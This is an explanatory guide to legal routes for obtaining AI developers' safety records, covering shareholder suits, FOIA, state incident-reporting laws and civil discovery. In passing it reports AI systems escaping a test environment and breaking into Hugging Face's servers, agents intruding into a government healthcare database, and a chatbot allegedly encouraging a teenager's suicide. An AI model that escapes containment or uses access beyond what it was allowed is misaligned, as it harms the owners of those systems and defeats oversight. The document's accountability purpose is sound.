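On November 11, 2026, Alphabet shareholder Phil Rosen filed suit in federal court in California against 13 of the company's directors and officers, including chief executive Sundar Pichai and Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin. Rosen alleges that the defendants let Google train AI on pirated books, scraped images, copied music and recorded voices while describing the work to investors as "responsible AI" (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet investor sues Pichai and 12 others over Google's AI training data*).

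The complaint contains claims for breach of fiduciary duty, unjust enrichment and misleading proxy statements, the documents shareholders receive before voting. Rosen also argues that Alphabet overpaid when it spent $169.6 billion buying back its own shares between April 2023 and November 2025, because investors did not know about the legal risks. He wants damages for Alphabet, the return of executive pay, and changes to how the board oversees compliance. Alphabet had not responded by late November.

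Rosen's theory avoids part of the business-risk objection because he accuses the directors of adopting an "unlawful business strategy", not just a dangerous one. His evidence that they knew about it may be weaker. Bot Mutiny's *Alphabet Shareholder Sues Pichai, Page, Brin and Board Over AI Training* (2026) lists earlier lawsuits that he cites as warnings, including two copyright suits that authors and artists filed in 2023 and 2024. Law360's *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags* summarizes the same theory. The earlier suits gave directors reason to ask questions, but they don't show whether the directors asked any. Board minutes could show that, but Rosen bases his allegations largely on his lawyers' investigation and expects more evidence from discovery, which he will get only if the suit survives.

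Shareholders have brought such a suit against Alphabet's directors before, over YouTube's handling of children's data. The US District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed it because the board had exercised adequate oversight and reasonably thought YouTube was complying with the law. The plaintiffs had found new memos, but the judge did not think the memos proved that a demand on the board would be futile.

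Rosen might also argue that the directors are not independent of Page and Brin, who he says hold 27.4% and 25.3% of the votes. Under Delaware law, the power to elect directors is not enough to show this, so he would need evidence of closer personal or financial ties.

Even a successful derivative suit may produce reforms instead of documents. Alphabet settled one over alleged anticompetitive conduct by promising to spend $500 million on compliance and oversight. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Requesting Supplemental Briefing* (2025), Judge Rita Lin noted that this was total, not additional, spending and asked how much the company had already planned to spend. She approved the settlement in September 2025 but awarded the plaintiffs' lawyers only $37 million of the $80 million they wanted, according to Law360's *In re Alphabet, Inc., Shareholder Derivative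 Litigation*. Bot Mutiny's *Oklahoma Law Enforcement Retirement System Sues Alphabet Directors* (2026) describes another suit, which an Oklahoma police pension fund brought against Alphabet's directors over privacy a year later.

### Enforcing a public benefit

Shareholders of a public benefit corporation can also sue to enforce the directors' duty to balance profit against other interests. Under section 367 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, the plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the company's shares. If the company is listed on a national exchange, the minimum is 2% of the shares or $2 million of stock, whichever is less.

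The lower figure makes a large difference at Anthropic. Oreskovic (2026), in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*, puts the company's value at $1.5 trillion, and 2% of that is $30 billion. The actual figure would be somewhat lower, because the valuation is fully diluted, meaning that it counts shares the company may have to issue later (Inquisitr, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion*, 2026). By contrast, $2 million buys about 24,100 shares at $83. Trading opened 34% higher on the first day, and at that price about 18,000 shares would have been enough. A single pension fund could sue, as could one hundred investors with $20,000 each acting together.

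OpenAI's shares are not listed, so its shareholders need the full 2%. Only large investors or an organized group of employees are likely to have that much.

Winning is much harder than meeting the threshold. Directors satisfy their duty if they are informed and have no conflict of interest, unless they make a decision that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning shares is not in itself a conflict. Unless the charter provides otherwise, a director without a conflict who gets the balance wrong has not acted in bad faith, so the usual protection from damages applies. Shareholders could still ask a judge to order a change in the company's conduct.

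Suppose shareholders sued Anthropic's directors for approving a model after a worrying test of its knowledge of biological weapons. The directors would probably win if they had read the results, heard from the safety team and decided that the benefits justified a release. Experts quoted in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) said the company has wide leeway in deciding how to measure whether it benefits society. The suit might still bring out useful information, because whether the directors were informed depends on what they read. Shareholders who got past a motion to dismiss would have a good argument for seeing the test results that managers gave the board, and any important results that managers left out.

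An oversight claim, by contrast, concerns whether directors tried to monitor a risk at all. A company might argue that an oversight claim about AI safety is really a balancing claim and so subject to the ownership threshold. If a judge disagreed, one share would be enough because, as Open Casebook explains, section 327 sets no minimum holding for ordinary derivative suits.

Shareholders of a public benefit corporation are also entitled to some information without suing. At least every two years, the company must send them a statement with the board's objectives for the public benefit, the standards it uses to measure progress, and factual information about the results. Anthropic has so many shareholders that such a statement would in practice be public. But the board chooses the standards, and the law doesn't specifically require test results or incident reports.

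### Securities class actions and the prospectus

Securities class actions are about what a company told investors. Under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, investors usually have to show that the company made a false or misleading statement about something important, that it did so knowingly or recklessly, and that they lost money as a result. Judges tend to dismiss claims about vague statements such as "we take safety seriously", because they doubt that investors rely on them. A company's statement that its model had passed a particular test would be easier to challenge.

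A suit against Alphabet shows how internal test results can become central to such a case. In May and June 2026, Pichai said publicly that Google's Gemini 3.5 Pro model would arrive in June. On July 16, Bloomberg reported that it was months behind schedule. Chris Stewart, a shareholder, sued on October 2 on behalf of investors who bought shares between May 19 and July 16. According to Bot Mutiny's *Alphabet Shareholder Lawsuit Says Company Misled Investors About Gemini 3.5 Pro Launch* (2026), Stewart alleges that Alphabet failed to disclose "disappointing training results". If the case reaches discovery, his lawyers could ask for those results. They would have much less reason to ask for safety tests unless those tests had contributed to the delay.

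The federal Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 automatically halts discovery while a motion to dismiss is pending. Congress wanted to stop investors from filing weak cases and using the cost of discovery to force a settlement. A judge can make an exception if particular discovery is needed to preserve evidence or prevent undue prejudice. The same rule probably applies to Rosen's suit because it includes a claim under the federal proxy rules.

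Investors' lawyers therefore rely heavily on former employees and journalists. In 2018, The Wall Street Journal reported that Google had found a flaw exposing users' data on its social network, Google+, and decided not to tell the public. The newspaper had seen an internal memo warning that disclosure would attract regulators, and its report made the memo public before investors sued. An appeals court revived their case in 2021, and Alphabet later agreed to pay $350 million.

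A company selling shares to the public for the first time faces a stricter rule. It must file a registration statement, which includes a prospectus for investors. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought in the offering can sue if the registration statement misstated an important fact, or left out one that was required or needed to keep the rest from being misleading. They don't have to prove that anyone meant to mislead them.

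The prospectus must cover the main risks of the investment, significant lawsuits, and known trends likely to affect the business. No rule specifically requires a list of safety tests or incidents, but a company can mislead investors by presenting something that has already happened as a mere possibility. A federal appeals court ruled in 2023 that investors could sue Facebook for warning that someone might misuse its users' data when Cambridge Analytica had already done so. An AI developer could face a similar claim if it warned that models might escape their test environments without disclosing that one already had.

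Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complains that Anthropic's prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, argues that it has little about risks to anyone other than investors. But securities law requires a prospectus to inform investors, so an omission about public safety supports a lawsuit only if it matters to the investment. Someone who bought at $83 also has no loss to recover under the 1933 law while the shares are worth more than that.

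### Terms that keep shareholders out of court

SpaceX, which owns xAI, has closed off most of these routes. Its bylaws require anyone who brings a derivative suit to own at least 3% of its shares, the highest threshold Texas law allows. Deminor's *How SpaceX's IPO Locks the Courthouse Door on Shareholders* puts that stake at about $53 billion, based on the offering value of $1.77 trillion. Deminor funds shareholder lawsuits, so it has an interest in opposing such rules, but the arithmetic is right. *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83* (Ortutay, 2026) put SpaceX's value at about $1.9 trillion in mid-November, which would raise the threshold to $57 billion. Officials at three large public pension funds wrote that probably only Elon Musk could meet the 3% requirement.

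The bylaws also ban class actions and jury trials. Mohsen Manesh, a law professor at the University of Oregon, explains in Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Maps Texas Strategy to Dodge Securities Class Actions* (2026) that the bylaws send every dispute first to the Texas Business Court, a state court that began hearing cases in 2024. That court cannot hear claims under the 1934 law, because Congress reserved them for federal courts. Once the Business Court issues a final ruling that it lacks jurisdiction, the bylaws send the shareholder to private arbitration.

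Each investor must then arbitrate alone. If more than three similar claims arise within three years, all but the earliest must wait. Few people would pay for arbitration to recover a loss on a handful of shares. Arbitration is also normally private, so outsiders might never see the evidence, such as an internal xAI safety report, or even the decision.

Lawyers disagree about whether Delaware companies can adopt arbitration clauses for securities claims. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates share offerings, dropped its opposition to such clauses in September 2025. But a month earlier, Delaware had brought in section 115(c), which requires any company rules about where shareholders may bring certain claims related to its business to let them sue in at least one Delaware court. Simpson Thacher (2025) reads the law as requiring companies to leave a state or federal court in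 Delaware open. Manesh and the commission's chairman, Paul Atkins, also think Delaware law prohibits mandatory arbitration of these claims.

Gavril and Tsui, in *Delaware Law Permits Companies to Adopt Mandatory Arbitration Clauses*, take the opposite view. They argue that section 115(c) applies only to people suing in their capacity as stockholders, whereas someone can bring a securities claim after selling every share. They add that federal arbitration law would override a state ban anyway. Both work for Freshfields, one of the two outside law firms listed on the cover of Anthropic's registration statement. Their reading of the statute is plausible, but a company that relied on it should expect a court challenge.

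The dispute matters less for oversight claims, because another part of section 115 prevents charters and bylaws from keeping those claims out of Delaware's courts. The minimum stake a shareholder needs to bring the main suits therefore varies widely.

| Suit | Minimum stake | Approximate value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Oversight suit at Anthropic | One share, owned when the wrong took place | $83 at the offering price |
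| Balancing suit at Anthropic | $2 million of stock, alone or as a group | 24,100 shares at the offering price |
| Balancing suit at OpenAI | 2% of the shares, alone or as a group | Depends on OpenAI's private valuation |
| Derivative suit at SpaceX | 3% of the shares | $53 billion at the offering value |

Anyone planning a securities suit against Anthropic should check its current charter and bylaws for forum and arbitration clauses, and check again just before filing, because boards can often change bylaws without a shareholder vote.

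## Requesting records that government agencies hold

People who own no shares in an AI company can still request the government's records about it under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), and they don't have to give a reason. But FOIA applies to agencies, not companies, so they can obtain only what the company gave the government or what officials wrote about it.

Courts apply this limit strictly. In *Forsham v. Harris* (1980), doctors asked for the raw data from a diabetes study that a federal agency had funded. The Supreme Court held that FOIA did not cover the data, because the researchers had kept it and the agency had never used its right to obtain a copy. Under the same rule, FOIA might not cover the logs from federal testing of an AI model if the testers used the model on the company's servers and the company kept the logs there.

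### Which agency to ask

The most obvious agency to ask for records is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that tests AI models. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in August 2024 to give it access to major new models before and after release. Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI* describes similar agreements from May 2026 and calls the testing voluntary. The Machine Herald's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI* (2026) reports that CAISI will test those three companies' models in classified environments.

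CAISI's files probably contain findings that outsiders would want to read. OpenAI said in September 2025 that the center had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer. Together, they could have let an attacker take control of the systems the agent was using. CAISI and its predecessor have published some evaluations, but the White House told the center to stop publishing them, according to a June 2026 Wall Street Journal report cited in The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026).

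That month, President Trump asked developers in Executive Order 14409 to give the government up to 30 days of access to their most advanced models before anyone else. According to an article on Mondaq, the order does not require companies to share models, though refusing could bring national security scrutiny. Developers therefore keep much of the control over what reaches the government's files.

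Other agencies hold different kinds of records.

| Agency | Records it may hold |
| --- | --- |
| Bureau of Industry and Security (Commerce Department) | Letters restricting access to a model |
| Defense Department | Contracts with AI developers, and tests of the products it buys |
| Energy Department | Tests of what models know about nuclear weapons |
| Federal Trade Commission | Companies' answers to its September 2025 orders about how they test companion chatbots for harm to children |
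| Securities and Exchange Commission | Letters between its staff and a company about a prospectus |

The Securities and Exchange Commission posts most of its letters online without a request, but it waits at least 20 business days after a share offering's registration takes effect. Its letters to Anthropic could therefore appear as early as mid-December 2026.

An agency may be an even better choice for a request if an AI model has interfered with its systems. For example, the federal agencies affected by the incidents Anthropic disclosed in October may have server logs and emails about those incidents. Anthropic would find it hard to claim the government's own logs as its confidential business information.

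### Filing, waiting and suing

A request must describe the records well enough for an employee to find them with reasonable effort. A request for "everything about AI safety" would fail. Protect Democracy's *Freedom of Information Act Request* (2026) is a good model. The nonprofit wanted to see the framework that the White House had drawn up under the June order for reviewing AI models before release. It asked four agencies for six categories of records, such as the "complete text" of the framework and any records identifying the companies taking part. It also asked the agencies to search text messages and messaging apps, and to list anything they withheld. It requested a fee waiver but agreed to pay up to $100 if the agencies refused the waiver.

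An agency has 20 working days to decide on a request, and can usually take ten more in unusual circumstances. Journalists and groups that publish information can ask for faster treatment if the subject is urgent, and the agency must decide whether to grant it within ten calendar days.

Actual waits are often much longer. The Department of Justice's *2025 Annual FOIA Report Summary* (2026) puts the average for simple requests at 49 days in the year to September 2025. About a quarter of complex requests took more than 100 days. The backlog grew by 27% to 339,671 requests. OGIS's *The Freedom of Information Act Ombudsman 2026 Report for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) found that major agencies had lost 16% of their full-time FOIA staff. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier*, the lawyer Adam Marshall writes that many reporters now use FOIA only for projects with book-length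 deadlines.

The Commerce Department averaged 20 to 30 days for simple requests. A request for an AI test report would probably count as complex, because officials would have to consult the developer and perhaps the intelligence agencies. Complex requests at the Defense Department took about 200 days on average in fiscal 2024, according to Blutstein (2025) in *FOIA News*.

When agencies reviewed records for release, they released at least part of them in 94% of cases but all of them in only 19%. Those figures exclude the many requests that ended for other reasons, most often because the agency found no records. They are also weak evidence about requests for AI records, because the Department of Homeland Security received 60% of all requests, many of them from people seeking immigration files.

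A requester who is refused can appeal within the agency. These appeals took an average of 94 days in 2025. If the agency upholds the refusal or misses its deadline, the requester can sue in federal court. The agency must then justify each withholding to a judge, usually in a list called a Vaughn index, which describes the records without revealing their contents. A requester who wins may recover legal fees.

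Protect Democracy went to court much sooner than most requesters. El-Mallawany (2026), in *Declaration of Deana El-Mallawany*, recounts that the group filed its requests on August 7. Ten days later, the Office of the National Cyber Director, a White House office, replied that it would need more than 20 days. Another White House office, the Office of Science and Technology Policy, refused to open an attachment and asked the group to paste its letter into an email. The Treasury and the Bureau of Industry and Security did not reply. The group sued on September 1, before the agencies' 20 working days to respond had passed. It could do so because FOIA allows a separate challenge when an agency refuses or ignores a request for faster treatment.

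### Confidential business information

FOIA has nine exemptions. Exemption 4, for trade secrets and confidential commercial information, is the main obstacle to getting documents that a company gave to an agency. It made up less than 1% of the exemptions agencies cited in 2025, but few requests concern a company's technology.

The Supreme Court made the exemption much easier to use in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). A South Dakota newspaper had asked the Agriculture Department how much each store received in food stamps. Courts had long required proof that releasing such information would cause the company substantial competitive harm, and the trial judge found the proof insufficient. The Supreme Court rejected that test and held that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has assured the owner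 of privacy. It did not decide whether the assurance is always necessary.

An AI developer can easily meet that standard because it already keeps unpublished test results private and can ask for a promise of confidentiality before handing them over. However, Congress amended FOIA in 2016 so that agencies must usually show that they reasonably foresee harm from a release. In *Seife v. FDA* (2022), a federal appeals court in New York decided that harm to the submitting company's commercial or financial interests is enough. A requester could argue that releasing an old result about a model no longer on sale would not cause such harm.

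Exemption 4 covers only information obtained from someone outside the government, so it could cover a score that Anthropic sent to CAISI but not one that CAISI calculated by running its own test. But officials can often withhold their own writing if it would reveal what a company told them. In 2023, the federal appeals court in Washington let the Federal Aviation Administration withhold Boeing's technical documents about the 737 MAX, along with the agency's comments on them. The passengers' group that sued wanted outside experts to check whether the aircraft was safe to fly again.

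### Security, deliberations and law enforcement

Exemption 1 covers information the government has properly classified to protect national security. Judges usually defer to officials about what would be dangerous to release. Officials can classify a document after someone requests it, though a senior official must take part in that decision.

Exemption 3 covers information that another federal law keeps secret. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects details of cyber threats and defenses that companies share with the government. Another law applies if a company and a federal laboratory sign a cooperative research and development agreement, a standard contract for joint research. The laboratory can then withhold commercially valuable results for up to five years, even if its own scientists produced them. A requester should therefore ask for the testing agreement as well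 as the test report.

Exemption 5 protects internal deliberations, legal advice and some communications with the president's advisers. It covers an official's draft recommendation to delay a model, but generally not a final policy. Facts are harder to withhold than opinions, unless releasing the facts would reveal the deliberation.

Exemption 7 protects law enforcement records if their release could cause certain kinds of harm, such as interfering with an open case. The Federal Trade Commission's governing statute also exempts from disclosure the documents that the agency compels companies to hand over when it investigates possible violations. Those documents remain exempt after the investigation ends.

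### How a company can block release

Under a 1987 executive order, an agency that is considering releasing a company's confidential information must generally notify the company and let it object. If the agency decides to release the information anyway, the company can file a reverse-FOIA suit, which asks a federal court to block the release.

In *Chrysler v. Brown* (1979), the Supreme Court allowed companies to use the general law on challenging agency decisions to try to block the release of their records. The company must show that the release would be unlawful or unreasonable. It can rely on the Trade Secrets Act, which makes it a crime for federal officials to disclose trade secrets and similar information without legal authority. The Act also discourages officials from voluntarily releasing a document that Exemption 4 might cover.

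A company or its trade association can also join a requester's lawsuit. After the Agriculture Department lost to the Argus Leader at trial and decided not to appeal, the Food Marketing Institute, which represents grocers, took over the case and won in the Supreme Court. A requester who persuades CAISI to release a report could face similar opposition from the developer.

### What requesters received in 2025 and 2026

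Most of the known requests about AI concern the government's own use of it, and none of the cases described here is aimed at a developer's safety tests. Law Street Media's *FOIA Requesters Probe Trump Administration AI Moves* describes a New York Times reporter's request for a Treasury staff member's conversations with chatbots. Mintz (2025) summarizes an October 2025 suit over agencies' use of AI to write regulations. American Oversight's *Complaint* (2026) seeks records about the influence of companies such as Palantir on how agencies manage data. Democracy Defenders Fund's *DDF Sues Department of Defense Over Failure to Disclose Senior Leadership's Records* (2026) concerns senior military officials' use of generative AI.

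Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) cites a White House official who reportedly acknowledged that the review framework was unclassified but said this did not oblige the administration to share it with everyone. Fortune (2026) reported that the administration had already shown a draft to companies including Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic.

The Office of Science and Technology Policy released 132 pages within two weeks of the suit. Marcus (2026) found them almost entirely redacted, apart from details such as the names of two officials who took part in the discussions (*Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*).

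The two sides agreed in September on a narrower request. On October 30, the government withheld all 30 remaining records, totaling 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reviews the index.

| Record | Pages | Exemptions cited |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models," dated July 31 | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security, dated May 24 | 7 | 5 |
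| 28 emails and letters to AI developers naming "trusted partners" cleared for early access to a model | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

The index gave the framework's title, length and date, and showed that officials had drawn the list of trusted partners from confidential customer lists. But it did not show what the framework requires or which companies take part.

Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these refusals as of early November. The government will have to explain how Exemption 1 covers a framework that an official had called unclassified. Exemption 5 also looks like a weak basis for withholding a finished policy that officials discussed with outside companies. Protect Democracy has a better chance of getting parts of the framework than of getting the list of partners, which contains information about the developers' customers.

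### A request for a federal test report

If CAISI wrote a report on its testing of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, a requester could ask for "any report on the testing of Claude Mythos 5 that CAISI completed by June 30, 2026, including appendices." The request would go to the FOIA office of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses CAISI. June 30 is the day the Bureau of Industry and Security lifted the restrictions in its June 12 order, which had led Anthropic to suspend access to Mythos 5 and another model worldwide.

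| Exemption | What the agency might withhold | The requester's best reply | Likely result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1: national security | Results on cyberattacks and weapons, if classified | Some pages contain no classified information | The agency keeps the results but may release general descriptions |
| 3: other federal laws | Software flaws that the tests exposed, or results covered by a research agreement | The agency must identify the law and show that it applies | The flaws stay secret; the rest depends on the agreement |
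| 4: business information | Anthropic's own tests and technical details | Anthropic has already published some of this | The agency keeps the unpublished details |
| 5: deliberations | Drafts, and advice on whether to restrict the model | Test scores are facts, not advice | The requester may get scores that no other exemption covers |
| 6: personal privacy | Names of junior testers | None worth making | The agency removes the names |
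| 7: law enforcement | Probably nothing, unless CAISI did the tests for an investigation | The tests were routine | The exemption does not apply |

The agency must release any part that it can reasonably separate from exempt material. The requester might receive a title page, a description of the methods and some passages that match what Anthropic has published. If the report's existence were classified, the agency could refuse to confirm or deny that it had the report.

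If the agency received the request on December 7, 2026, it would have until January 6, 2027 to decide, or January 21 with an extension. It would probably miss both dates if it waited for Anthropic's objections.

A request about a Chinese model with public weights might have a better chance. CAISI can download such a model without the developer's help, so Exemption 4 would cover little or nothing in the report. The agency could still classify the results.

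### State records laws

Every state has its own public-records law, with different deadlines and exemptions. Some states restrict who can request records. Delaware, for example, gives that right to its own citizens. California agencies have ten days to say whether they have records they can release, though LCW's *AB 370* (2025) notes that they can extend the deadline in unusual circumstances.

Local agencies can hold useful records too. Under Pennsylvania law, someone could ask the Philadelphia police for their emails with Anthropic about the false tip from a Claude model. The police would have five business days to respond or claim more time, and they could probably withhold the tip itself as part of a criminal investigation.

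The California law that makes large AI developers report safety incidents to the state is called SB 53. Its text on Counsel Stack exempts three kinds of report from the state's public-records law:

- reports of critical safety incidents
- developers' assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally
- reports from employees under the law's whistleblower rules

The Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports, can share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. CalMatters (2025) reported that officials may redact the reports even when sharing them this way. A copy sent to a federal agency would become subject to FOIA, because a state exemption does not bind federal agencies, but the developer could still rely on Exemption 4.

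Starting January 1, 2027, the office must produce an annual summary of "anonymized and aggregated information" instead of the reports. The summary must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Few companies are large enough to fall under the law's main requirements, so even a short description of an incident could identify the developer. Officials may therefore publish little more than totals.

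The summary may also miss important incidents. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the incident. The public learned about it mainly from OpenAI, which published a 37-page report in August, and from outside researchers OpenAI had invited to investigate.

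New York's RAISE Act, which also requires large developers to report serious incidents, takes effect on January 1, 2027. The state amended the act in 2026 to follow SB 53 more closely, and the amended act appears to give developers' incident reports similar protection. Even without a specific exemption, New York's Freedom of Information Law lets agencies withhold trade secrets and business records whose release would substantially injure a company's competitive position. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will publish annual reports.

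Supporters of this secrecy can argue that companies will describe incidents more candidly if competitors and hackers cannot read the reports. That is a good reason to withhold details of an unfixed security flaw, but a weaker reason to withhold the developer's name or the date of an incident, because the law requires developers to report those incidents anyway.

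## Obtaining documents through a civil lawsuit

California's public-records exemption stops state officials from releasing an AI developer's incident reports, but it does not stop a judge from ordering the developer to hand over its own copies in a lawsuit. The documents a plaintiff can get depend largely on their legal claim.

### Who can sue an AI company

Users and their families can sue over injuries. Matthew and Maria Raine filed *Raine v. OpenAI* in San Francisco Superior Court in August 2025, four months after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts and helped him plan his death, and their claims include product liability, negligence and wrongful death. Such claims make the company's knowledge relevant. The Raines say that OpenAI rushed safety testing of GPT-4o, the model Adam used, to launch it before a Google product,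 and that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm.

OpenAI denied responsibility in November 2025, arguing that Adam had misused ChatGPT and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. By then, both sides had already begun requesting information through discovery. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had asked the family for a list of everyone who attended Adam's memorial service. Any trial date or settlement can be checked on the court's docket.

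Copyright owners have filed dozens of lawsuits over the material companies use to train models. One group of authors settled with Anthropic for $1.5 billion, according to AsiaOne's *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026). Rivals can also sue. In September 2025, xAI accused OpenAI of stealing trade secrets by hiring away xAI's engineers, and Elon Musk has separately sued OpenAI over its change of corporate form. Consumers can sue over false advertising or misuse of their data.

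Nonprofits have a harder time because AI models rarely injure them directly. But on November 12, 2026, four of them filed *Irreplaceable Education Fund v. Anthropic* in San Francisco, seeking a court order to bar Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing more advanced models. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* lists incidents in which AI agents acted outside their limits, including the escape from OpenAI's test environment in July 2026 and an intrusion into an Australian government healthcare database. The nonprofits argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026).

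California's Unfair Competition Law lets private plaintiffs sue only if they have lost money or property. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the state's Supreme Court held that an organization can meet this requirement by spending resources to counter a practice that threatens its existing mission, as long as the spending is separate from the lawsuit. The four nonprofits will probably rely on that ruling. They may have more trouble persuading a judge that a court, rather than a legislature, should decide whether to halt an industry's research.

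The case was still in its first weeks in early December 2026. Defendants in California normally have 30 days to respond after receiving the complaint, so the companies' first responses were not due before mid-December.

### When discovery opens

A plaintiff can usually demand documents much sooner in a California court than in a federal one. In federal court, the two sides must first hold a conference to plan discovery, often two or three months after the suit begins. In California, a plaintiff can send document requests ten days after delivering the complaint to the company.

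| | Federal court | California court |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First document requests | The plaintiff may deliver them more than 21 days after the complaint, but the deadline for answering runs from the planning conference | 10 days after delivering the complaint |
| Time to answer | 30 days | 30 days |
| Likely answer date if the company received the complaint on December 7, 2026 | March 2027 | Around January 20, 2027 |
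| What the plaintiff can ask for | Anything relevant to a claim or defense and proportionate to the case | Anything relevant to the subject of the case that may lead to admissible evidence |
| Depositions | Normally ten per side, seven hours each | No general limit on their number; normally seven hours each |

Companies often ask the judge to pause discovery while they try to get the case dismissed. Federal and California judges can grant the pause but do not have to, except in securities suits and a few other situations. One of these is when a defendant in California files a special motion to strike a suit that targets protected speech, which halts discovery until the judge rules on the motion. An AI company sued over its chatbot might file one, arguing that the model's answers are speech.

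The nonprofits could therefore use their suit to request frontier safety records within weeks. This will probably take longer, because California judges who handle complex cases often pause discovery until they have met with the lawyers.

### From preservation to a motion to compel

A company must keep relevant evidence as soon as it should expect a lawsuit, even if nobody has filed one. It has to suspend any automatic deletion that would destroy the evidence. Someone planning to sue should send a letter listing exactly what to keep, such as the user's conversations, the version of the model that produced them, and any internal warnings the conversations triggered.

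Judges can limit how much data a company must preserve for a lawsuit. Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Litigating Platform Design* (2025), which reviews discovery disputes in ten technology cases, describes a suit over TikTok's tracking of people on thousands of other websites. The judge required the company to preserve only a one-day sample of part of the data.

The plaintiff then sends document requests. In a case like *Raine*, the plaintiff might request "all tests of GPT-4o's responses to users expressing suicidal intent, completed before its release, including prompts, outputs and grading instructions." The company will usually object to some requests as irrelevant or too burdensome. Federal judges decide whether a burden is proportionate partly by considering how important the documents are and whether the plaintiff could get the information another way.

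Parties often disagree about what time period discovery should cover. In the federal litigation over social media addiction, Meta offered to search its general records only back to 2015. The judge chose a different starting date for each feature, going back to 2006 for Facebook's news feed. By the same reasoning, a plaintiff suing over a current AI model could ask for tests of earlier models, but would need to show that the company had carried over the feature or training method at issue.

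Plaintiffs should also ask for outside evaluations. In a suit over gambling with Roblox's virtual currency, Roblox argued that the plaintiffs should get such evaluations from the organizations that did them. The judge ordered Roblox to produce its own documents about outside reviews of its safety for children, except those on some subjects, such as terrorism content. Frontier developers also hire outside testers, so the ruling is a useful precedent for anyone who wants the testers' reports.

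For emails and chat messages, the two sides negotiate a list of search terms and a list of custodians, the employees whose files the company will search. YouTube wanted to search the files of its current chief executive, Neal Mohan, but not those of his predecessor, Susan Wojcicki. The judge added Wojcicki, who had led the company through several major launches, and limited the search of Mohan's files to the period since January 2023. In a suit over an AI model, a plaintiff would want the custodian list to include the head of safety, the engineers who ran the tests, and the executives who approved the release.

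Companies may claim that a search is technically impossible. Snap said that one search term might crash its document system, and the judge made it provide sworn statements from its software vendor. Companies can also accidentally reveal information through their search terms. In June 2024, OpenAI sent The New York Times a list of terms that included "Giraffe", the name of an internal project that later became central to the newspaper's case.

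Lawyers also question witnesses under oath in depositions. They can ask an individual engineer what they knew, or require the company to choose a representative and prepare them to answer on its behalf. Deposing the company is especially useful to outsiders, who may not know which employee ran a test. Judges sometimes block depositions of top executives who have no unique knowledge of the facts.

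When evidence is too sensitive or too large to copy, the two sides may agree on an inspection, in which the plaintiff's experts examine source code or data on the company's computers. In a privacy suit against TikTok, the plaintiffs complained that the company offered only a restricted inspection in Los Angeles, even though a judge had ordered it to produce all current and historical source code. Federal rules also let a party "test" what the other side produces, which could support a request to run new prompts on a model.

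If the company still refuses, the plaintiff can file a motion to compel, which asks the judge to order the company to produce the documents. The lawyers must first try to settle the dispute themselves. In federal court, the losing side usually has to pay the other's costs for the motion unless its position was reasonable. In California, a plaintiff who receives an inadequate answer generally has 45 days to file the motion, and one who misses that deadline can lose the right to compel the documents.

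### What makes AI evidence different

A chatbot company may store billions of conversations. An injured user can often download their own, but a plaintiff who wants to show that a problem is common needs other people's conversations too. These may contain medical details, confessions or business secrets, and the people who wrote them have no lawyer in the case.

Companies also retire models. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, during the Raines' suit over it. Removing a model from a product doesn't necessarily delete its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to keep the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. But to fully recreate a conversation, an expert also needs the hidden instructions the company gave the model, any stored memories about the user, and the filters that checked its answers.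 Even then, the model may answer differently because most chatbots choose their words partly at random.

A test score is hard to interpret without details of the test. If OpenAI reported that a model responded safely to 95% of messages about self-harm, a plaintiff would want to know whether the test used single messages or long conversations like Adam Raine's. A request for test results should therefore cover the prompts, the transcripts, the grading instructions and the results of any tests the company abandoned.

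Training records cause the opposite problem, because a company can hand over far more than anyone could read. A plaintiff needs tools to search the records as well as access to them.

### *New York Times v. OpenAI*

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, alleging that they had copied its articles to build their models and that ChatGPT sometimes repeated the articles to users. A judicial panel combined a dozen similar cases in April 2025 and sent them to Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*). Magistrate Judge Ona Wang oversees discovery.

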